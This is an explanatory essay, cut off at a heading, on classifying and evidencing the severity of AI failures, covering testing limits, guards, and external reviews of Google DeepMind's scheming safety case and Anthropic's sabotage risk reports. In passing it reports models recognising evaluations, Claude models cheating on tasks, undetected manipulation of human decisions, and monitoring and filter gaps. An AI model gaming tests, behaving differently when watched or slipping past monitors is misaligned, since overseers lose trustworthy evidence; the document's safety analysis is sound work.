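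Cox himself proposed a fix, a set of rules for risk matrices, which Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in the top category (red) should be larger than every risk in the bottom one (green), and a small increase should not move a risk straight from the bottom to the top. Risks of equal size should also share a category as far as the grid allows. Only one arrangement of a three-by-three grid satisfies these rules. Cells with the lowest probability or the lowest consequence are green, the cell with the highest probability and consequence is red, and the rest are yellow.

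This arrangement is consistent but poorly suited to catastrophes. If both scales run from 0 to 1 in three equal parts, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is rated green. Under the US military's stricter matrix, a catastrophic hazard ranks as at least a medium risk until designers eliminate it.

Scales that rise in factors of ten reduce the problem. An assessor can number the bands on both scales and add the two numbers for each risk. A risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's can't be the smaller of the two. A one-point difference can still mislead, because each cell covers a hundredfold range of risk.

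The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes bands with numerical limits, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year on one site. A matrix cell can also show an expected rate of harm, such as £45,000 a year, instead of a word like "moderate". An organisation could add these rates to check whether many small risks amount to a large one.

This helps only if the assessor enters more than one outcome for each failure. In the Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment*, part of a tool for assessing uses of AI, staff determine the likelihood and consequence for each category of risk. For the coding agent, they would need to enter each severity class separately, with its expected number of events.

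Caputo and colleagues, including Wisakanto, also favour numerical limits on several outcomes at once. In their illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might not. Where the uncertainty is too large for numbers, they propose that developers describe a set of harmful scenarios in advance. A system would be placed in the top tier if a scenario fully occurred, and in a lower tier if there were signs that part of it had. Developers could apply this to loss of control, for which nobody has good probabilities, but they would be ranking how far a scenario had progressed rather than how often to expect it.

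## How much evidence can show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

A developer needs a probability for each step in an event tree. For common failures, it can test the system and count how often they occur. A catastrophic failure should be so rare that testers never see one, so the developer has to work out how much can be concluded from tests in which none occurred.

### The rule of three

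Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

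*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. The result, 3/*n*, is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate and is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million uses. If customers then use the system 100 million times, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to 300 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would require about three billion tests without a failure.

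The next table applies the rule to the aviation limits, assuming a developer can run 1,000 copies of the system continuously.

| Class | Tolerated rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

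Reclassifying a failure from "catastrophic" to "major" replaces an impossible test with one that takes less than two weeks, which gives even well-meaning developers a strong incentive to choose the lower severity class.

Collecting enough evidence from live use could take decades and would expose the public to the risk in the meantime. The coding agent described earlier does a million tasks a day and causes a catastrophe about once in ten billion tasks. To support that rate, the developer would need 30 billion tasks without a catastrophe, which would take 82 years. Over that period, an agent that exactly met the limit would cause three catastrophes on average.

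### Two classic results from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, so a tester running 10,000 units at once would expect to wait 114 years to see a failure. That one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

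Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether repeated testing and repair could reach the target sooner. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs are the hardest to find because they rarely cause failures, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

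They found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. It could help with an AI model that a hospital consults once a month, but someone would still have to decide whether each of several million answers was right.

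Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they derived a simple formula:

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After *t*₀ hours without failure, a system has even odds of surviving another *t*₀ hours. For example, after 1,000 failure-free hours, the odds of surviving another 1,000 are even. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of observation, or about 114,000 years.

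An observer who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to have this confidence before the test begins.

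A developer's track record could supply a little of that trust. If a method has produced *n* good systems out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company that has built ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is safe would be 11 in 12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it is unsafe, and the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

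In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers thought their earlier message still held, although cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether a result is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

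AI developers often use another model as the oracle. If it wrongly flags one good result in 10,000, three billion tests would produce about 300,000 false alarms for someone to check. A type of failure that the oracle never flags is worse, because the developer can't find it by running more tests.

### Why AI tests support even less

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A developer might create a million tests by writing 1,000 situations and rewording each one 1,000 times. If the coding agent responds the same way to every version of a situation, the tests count as only 1,000 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

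The tests also have to resemble real use. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where customers will deploy it. In the coding agent example, one failure in 10,000 happened at an emergency service, so a test set based on typical customers might not include any emergency services.

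Each update to a system raises again the question of how much evidence is enough. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures could rule this out. Programmers can see which lines of code they changed, but further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. It is therefore hard to justify using the old version's failure-free record as evidence for the new one.

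Attackers cause a different problem because they look for the inputs that fail. A jailbreak that ordinary users would stumble on once in ten million conversations could work close to 100% of the time for someone who knows it, and that person can share it. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is more realistic than random testing. But if the testers find nothing, the developer has learned only that those testers failed in the time they had. Bloomfield and Rushby say that red-teaming and other "black box" methods, which examine a system's behaviour without an understanding of how it works inside, deliver very low confidence.

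Models may also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be an evaluation. Across pairs containing one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the evaluation the higher estimate 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. The study tested models from early 2025, and more capable ones may well do better.

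A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a developer can't assume that the result applies to live work. Suppose the coding agent recognises 80% of a million tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200,000 are evidence of how it behaves in live work, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 15 in a million. Developers probably lose the most evidence about the most severe failures, because a staged disaster is easier to recognise than a task copied from real records. A developer can copy an ordinary billing task, but it has to stage the collapse of an ambulance service.

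### Putting a number on the risk anyway

Some researchers would still estimate the probability and state how unsure they are. Wisakanto and colleagues do this in the probabilistic risk assessment described earlier. They want assessors to write down their assumptions, since a false assumption about a model's behaviour or its safeguards can invalidate the whole assessment.

The best argument for numbers is that they show how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an agent's rate of catastrophe is one in a billion per hour, but sees a 1% chance that some assumption is wrong and the rate is one in 10,000. The expected rate is:

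0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The calculated result is about 1,000 times the catastrophic limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Readers could not learn this from a sentence such as "we are highly confident that the agent meets the limit." The calculation also shows that the developer should investigate the doubtful assumption before paying for more tests of the same kind.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in 2011. They argued that nobody can be certain a system meets its limit, and that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty. If the calculation shows few grounds for confidence before release, they consider that a benefit of the method.

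They also reported that some practitioners they respected firmly opposed demanding such numbers for design mistakes, because they thought it wasted resources and tempted people to deceive themselves. A figure like 10⁻⁹ can look like a measurement when it is a guess. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raised a related concern that specific numerical thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy lacked a rigorous justification.

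An honest range can also be too wide to settle a decision. If an assessor can only say that a failure rate is between one in 10,000 and one in ten billion per hour, the range includes the limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. A reviewer would still learn from it that the evidence does not support a "catastrophic" entry, which many safety documents do not reveal.

Wisakanto and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is that an AI system's failure rate can change as it develops ways of failing that its designers never considered. Even a soundly calculated estimate might therefore not hold three months later.

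### Asking for rigour instead of a rate

Aviation regulators avoid the problem by requiring software developers to complete set tasks rather than prove a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements, although the checks are fairly basic, mainly code review, analysis and testing. They trace accidents to wrong or missing requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

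Littlewood and Strigini argue that aviation regulators demand a very low failure rate, accept that nobody can prove it, and then certify the software by another method that is also insufficient. In 2011 they found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still could not agree on what following the practices for a given level proved about a system's reliability. They would rather treat good practice as evidence that a program has no faults. That could be true of a short program that shuts down a reactor, but the argument is much weaker for a language model, because nobody expects one to be free of faults.

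Relying on a standard can also discourage useful measurement. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer that does only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce the risk.

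Two documents from 2024 are attempts to extend the approach to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, which adds to the car industry's safety standards, covers how developers derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its training and test data, and argue from evidence that the component is safe. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes what the agency calls learning assurance, in which a manufacturer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represents them properly, and checks how the trained model performs on data it was not trained on.

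Both move much of the rigour from the code to the data. That seems reasonable for a component with one job, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, because engineers can list the relevant weather, light and runway types. But EASA expected to restrict machine learning in software at levels A and B, which cover the most severe failures (catastrophic and hazardous), until it had more experience.

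The approach depends on traceability. In ordinary aviation software, an engineer can point to the lines that carry out a requirement and the tests that check them, and a reviewer can question any line that serves no requirement. But nobody can point to the weights in the coding agent that carry out "never change a live setting without approval". The agent's developers may have trained it on thousands of examples of asking first, but those examples show what the developers wanted, not what the model learned.

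The usual measures of thorough testing are also uninformative for neural networks. Level C requires tests that run every statement in a program. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same few calculations with different numbers, so a handful of prompts could run nearly all of it. A developer could quickly meet the requirement without learning anything about how the agent treats approvals.

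Developers can still follow some established safety practices, such as recording exactly which model they tested, controlling changes, and having independent people check the results. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports the views of practitioners in several industries. One, from telecoms, wanted separate AI systems to produce a piece of code and its guardrails, much as companies keep developers and testers apart. Another, who works on driver assistance, had a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that figure through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

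Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI developers can reach the standards for critical systems by working harder at ordinary methods. A critical system can need several orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday one, and they argue that achieving this requires a different way of building the system.

### Restricting what the system can reach

Bloomfield and Rushby favour depending less on the AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they propose surrounding an AI component with "guards", simpler components that check its behaviour and that engineers can understand well enough to trust. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticise the field's move from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI". One of the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* put the advice more bluntly, saying "box it in and prove it".

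Limits on claims about software reliability predate modern AI. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers had to add separate safety mechanisms so that the plant did not need more reliable software.

Adding a guard can greatly reduce the evidence a developer needs. Suppose the coding agent attempts a dangerous change in fewer than one task in 100,000, and the guard misses fewer than one dangerous change in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous change gets through in fewer than one in a billion tasks. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 tasks in which the agent attempts no dangerous change and 30,000 tests in which the guard misses none. Showing the same rate for the agent alone would take about three billion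 tasks without a dangerous attempt.

The multiplication is invalid if the guard tends to miss the changes that the agent gets wrong. Designing the guard separately helps less than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone. A short program that blocks every change to a fixed list of settings avoids much of this problem because it doesn't have to judge whether a change is wise.

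A developer can justify a lower severity class only by removing the worst outcome, which a guard, like most safeguards, doesn't do. For example, an ambulance service could let the agent work only on a copy of its dispatch software, with no login for the live system and no automatic route for changes to reach it. The worst the agent could then do directly is waste some engineers' time, so "minor" might be an accurate class. If engineers later copied its changes into the live system, the developer would need to classify that route separately.

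The most important claim in the safety case is then that the restriction works, and the developer has to test the restriction as hard as it would have tested the agent. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated before the Hugging Face attack, and anyone who had classed their possible failures as minor because of that isolation would have been wrong.

Restriction also makes agents less useful, because customers buy them to act on live systems. It works best where a guard can measure danger simply. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, where a few readings of temperature, pressure and flow can show whether the core is safe. No comparable gauge exists for a conversation in which a model gives medical advice or helps with a chemistry question. A guard would have to interpret the conversation, and the component most able to do that is another AI model, whose reliability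 is hard to prove for most of the same reasons.

For such systems, a developer may be unable to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Littlewood and Strigini described the options in 2011. The developer can withhold the system, or deploy it and admit that confidence in its safety is limited. Society can also set a looser limit, at least for the system's early years, but Littlewood and Strigini wanted people to make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

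## How can an outside reviewer check a developer's classification?

An outside reviewer can independently grade the severity of an AI system's possible failures, compare the grades with the developer's, and find out why they differ. Published reviews of frontier AI developers have so far done parts of this. In April 2026, a team of six published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which neither defined severe harm nor analysed criticality. The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its models at least three times since October 2025.

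### Google DeepMind's claim

Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025, in a paper led by Mary Phuong called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when deployed inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
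- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Google DeepMind supported the premise about Gemini with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It supported the premise about what a model would need for sabotage partly with an analogy to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

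This argument depends heavily on how "severe" is defined, because a lower threshold for severe harm means a model needs less ability to reach it. For example, a model that could never take over a company might still cause a billion-dollar outage.

### How the reviewers worked

The team describes its work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each member spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents. The team thanks Phuong for the clarification but reports no reply to its criticisms.

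The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, developed with Rushby. It requires a developer to justify each step from evidence to claims, and the case succeeds only if no remaining credible doubt could change its conclusion.

The team members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the test results. They also built three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. These challenged Google DeepMind's reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the organisation itself, such as how it controls changes to a model. As Leveson had recommended, the team set out to show that the system was unsafe.

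### What counts as severe, and how critical is the system?

The safety case did not define "severe harm" or explain why it excluded lesser harm. Google DeepMind has said elsewhere that society should set the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, the developer has to state the scale of harm its case covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property.

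They therefore adopted their own definition, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They describe the RAISE threshold as more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, so an incident that killed 70 people would be catastrophic under that law but not severe in their review.

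The case also had no analysis of criticality, so a reader could not tell how strong its evidence needed to be. The reviewers assessed criticality themselves, using three factors.

| Factor | What they considered | Their finding |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Google DeepMind's stated concern with severe harm, and outcomes such as worldwide disruption of Google's services | Highest level |
| Exposure | "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users | Substantial either way |
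| Controllability | Scheming is covert by definition, and the case gave few details of human oversight | Uncertain |

They concluded that the system was highly critical, but did not assign a formal level such as ASIL D under ISO 26262. In the car or aviation industry, a system with a comparable profile would need the strictest assurance, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

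A reviewer has to rate the hazard as if Google DeepMind could be wrong to deny that the model might scheme, because criticality determines how much evidence that denial needs. This answers a defender of the case who might object that the reviewers assumed what Google DeepMind denied. Carmakers do much the same when they rate a malfunction without counting the car's own safety mechanisms.

The exposure rating is less well supported. Carmakers rate exposure by how often a dangerous situation arises, but the reviewers mostly considered how many people Google's products reach. "Substantial" might be too high if only a small research team used the model and the model had no access to those products. Google DeepMind could settle this by saying who uses the model and what it can access.

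### Two accidents that needed no stealth

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do a lot of damage, even though no one had hidden it.

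Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counter-example by their definition. Google DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, while its safety case was about scheming. I think this is only a limited defense, because if an honest mistake can get past the usual checks, a deliberate change that looks like one probably can too. Google DeepMind's main claim was also broader, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming.

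The tests supported the case less than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The reviewers found moderate evidence that the model did badly at these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use, where its tools, memory and permissions could make up for its weaknesses.

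In a Google DeepMind test of sabotaged decisions, current models swayed people's choices 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. If a developer cites controllability to lower a severity class because a person approves each action, it should have to explain why that person would do better than the people in the test.

### What the review could not settle

The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be somewhat harsh for a research paper. Google DeepMind may also have hazard logs and risk targets that it did not publish.

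The reviewers' judgements were mostly qualitative, and another team might have weighed the same evidence differently. They tried a formal method for weighing it and found the exercise useful, though its outputs were not directly useful. The review covers one round of criticism, so it leaves open whether Google DeepMind could answer it. It shows that the published case did not establish its claim, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

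### METR's access to Anthropic

METR had much better access. Anthropic's reports concern sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The severity is therefore fixed at "catastrophic", so a rating such as "very low" mainly describes likelihood.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the sabotage risk from the models the company had deployed in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and answers to questions.

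METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts the conclusion depended on, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions, so METR asked how much of this pressure there had been. Anthropic first said it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR's follow-up mattered because a reviewer who only collected answers would have accepted the first one.

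METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasons. It thought Claude Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims without writing about them and might behave differently when it recognised a test. These concerns didn't change METR's verdict, largely because the model had limited abilities.

### Agreement with the rating but not the evidence

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but had two major objections. Anthropic had shown METR five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

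One of METR's concerns was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. However, it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

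METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main source was a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The section under review covered the risk of a catastrophe if AI automated research. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

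Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly said so. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

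METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. A review should give separate verdicts on the class and on the developer's support for it, because a class that is right for reasons the developer did not give may be wrong for the next model.

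In March, METR had also said it would be less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That record is fairly good evidence about the model's ability, because many users try to get as much as possible out of a new model, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR hopes to limit developers to redacting such reviews. In its later pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though METR cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR also acknowledged after its first review that it had taken many of Anthropic's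 statements on good faith and that a developer could have gamed the process.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept the same two words for its overall misalignment rating from October 2025 until August 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by its deployed models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
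| April 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but kept the same label, which shows that one label can cover different levels of risk. Anthropic published the August rating in a report covering the period to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists some of the problems that Anthropic's report discloses, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

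It is hard to say how large the change to "low" was. METR's October 2025 review described the same risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its conclusions, apparently with the same meaning. Anthropic's February report also used both terms for automated research. If a developer attached a probability range to each term, a reviewer could check whether the evidence had moved the risk estimate into a different range.

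Anthropic changed another rating in August because a safeguard had not been working as the company believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for these contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap, though the new rating is still no higher than "low". A reviewer who tested only how well the filters worked would have missed that they weren't running on these chats.

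### An audit procedure

These reviews suggest a procedure for checking severity classes. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some steps are inferences from the reviews or from older industries.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scale | Defines each class and the system under review | Google DeepMind review |
| Grade first | Classes the failures before seeing the developer's classes | Google DeepMind review, for criticality and risk pathways; inferred for individual failures |
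| Compare | Lists every difference, whether the developer's class is higher or lower | Google DeepMind review, for criticality and risk pathways; inferred for individual failures |
| Find the assumption | Changes one assumption at a time to see which one changes the class | Inferred; METR's checklist also tests facts on which a conclusion depends |
| Remove the safeguards | Classes the failure again without them, and checks that they were running | Inferred from ISO 26262 and the gap in Anthropic's filters |
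| Merge related entries | Combines entries that share a cause or an outcome | Inferred from ISO 26262's rule against dividing situations too finely |
| Check the triggers | Asks which changes would invalidate the class and who watches for them | Google DeepMind review and METR |

It helps if reviewers grade failures before seeing the developer's classes, because a reviewer who has already read "major" tends to look for reasons to justify it. The developer can hand over its hazard log with the classes removed. At least two reviewers should then grade each failure separately before discussing it, as the Google DeepMind reviewers recommend for their own assessments.

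Reviewers know less about the system than its developer does, so they will sometimes classify a failure as more severe than it is. A difference between the two classifications is therefore a reason to ask the developer about it, not proof of an error. A reviewer who classified every failure as "catastrophic" would catch every classification that was too low, but the developer would learn nothing from the review.

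Reviewers may have to sample a long hazard log. Suppose a log has 500 entries below the top class, and 5% of them are classed too low. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one entry is wrong, the chance falls to 12%. Reviewers should therefore also check entries just below a class boundary and entries whose class depends on a safeguard.

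Reviewers checking a safeguard need to know how much activity it covers as well as how often it works. METR's March review, for instance, recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% towards 100%. If a monitor covers only a tenth of dangerous actions and catches 99% of those, it catches about 10% overall.

### A worked example: the cloud outage

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes a scenario in which a coding agent changes a cloud service's configuration, an engineer approves the change, and the service later fails under ordinary variations in load. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible. The agent would need to be able to write code, but would not need stealth or situational awareness. The following version is invented, including the company and all the numbers.

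A cloud company serves four regions. Its coding agent proposes changes to six kinds of settings, including how traffic moves between data centres, and an engineer approves each change. The company uses this scale.

| Class | Harm from one event | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $1 million | Once a year |
| Major | $1 million to under $100 million, or an injury | Once in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | $100 million or more, or a death | Once in 10,000 years |

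The company's hazard log has six entries, one for each kind of setting. In each, the company states that a faulty change could cause an outage, classes the outage as "major" and estimates that it would happen once in 20 years. By these ratings, every entry is within the limit.

Two reviewers grade the six entries in the log without seeing the developer's classes or rates. Both call all six "catastrophic", one because they think an outage could spread to every region and the other because some of the customers are hospitals.

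An outage costs customers $15 million per region per hour. The company assumed that an outage would affect one region and last two hours. The reviewers think it could affect four regions and last six hours, so they change each assumption separately to see which one affects the classification.

| Assumption | Loss | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One region, two hours (the company's view) | $30 million | Major |
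| One region, six hours | $90 million | Major |
| Four regions, two hours | $120 million | Catastrophic |
| Four regions, six hours | $360 million | Catastrophic |
| Any outage in which a hospital patient dies | Any amount | Catastrophic |

The outage's spread changes its class, but its length alone does not, so the reviewers ask what happens to traffic when a region fails. They learn that it moves automatically to the other regions, which don't have enough spare capacity at busy times, so the company's assumption holds at night but not at midday.

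**Removing the safeguards.** The two-hour estimate and the company's likelihood estimate both depend on engineers reversing the change. For each kind of setting, a dangerous change goes live once every two years, and engineers reverse nine out of ten before traffic peaks, which gives one outage every 20 years. Reversing a change could prevent some outages and shorten others, but the reviewers find that the reversal tool runs on the same network, so it may be unavailable once an outage has begun. They therefore count reversal towards likelihood only and use six hours for severity.

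All six entries describe the same hazard, a faulty change that causes an outage, so a reviewer can merge them. Together they give 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 outages a year, or about one every three years. This is three times the limit for a major failure, so outages would be too frequent even if the company were right to class them as major. To meet the catastrophic limit, the company would have to show that at most one outage in 3,000 spreads or kills someone (0.3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0001 a year). By the rule of three, this would take about 9,000 realistic trial outages in which neither happened.

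Here, splitting the hazard by cause made it look less frequent. Splitting it by region could have made it look less severe, because a $360 million outage would appear as four $90 million losses, each classed as "major".

An outside reviewer can also check what would prompt the developer to reclassify a failure. The only trigger in the log is the company's yearly review of each entry. The reviewers propose that the company also reclassify the failure if it updates the model, lets the agent apply changes without approval, connects another region or finds in a drill that engineers can't reverse a change. Google DeepMind's case had a looser condition, extending to a model's immediate successors within four months. METR has asked Anthropic for more specific conditions. It wanted Anthropic to state in the Opus 4.6 report that the conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude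 model at scale with weaker safeguards.

The company could limit an outage to one region by applying each change to one region at a time and preventing traffic from moving automatically between regions. This would cap the financial loss at about $90 million, within the "major" class. But the hospitals would still rely on the service, so the reviewers would keep the failure classified as "catastrophic" until the company showed that the hospitals could treat emergencies without it.

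## Who should have the last word on the class?

Under some safety standards, the severity class a developer assigns determines how independent the developer's assessor must be. A developer that classes a hazard too low therefore gets a less independent check on that mistake. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither state lets an auditor overrule a developer's severity class.

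### A low class brings a lighter review

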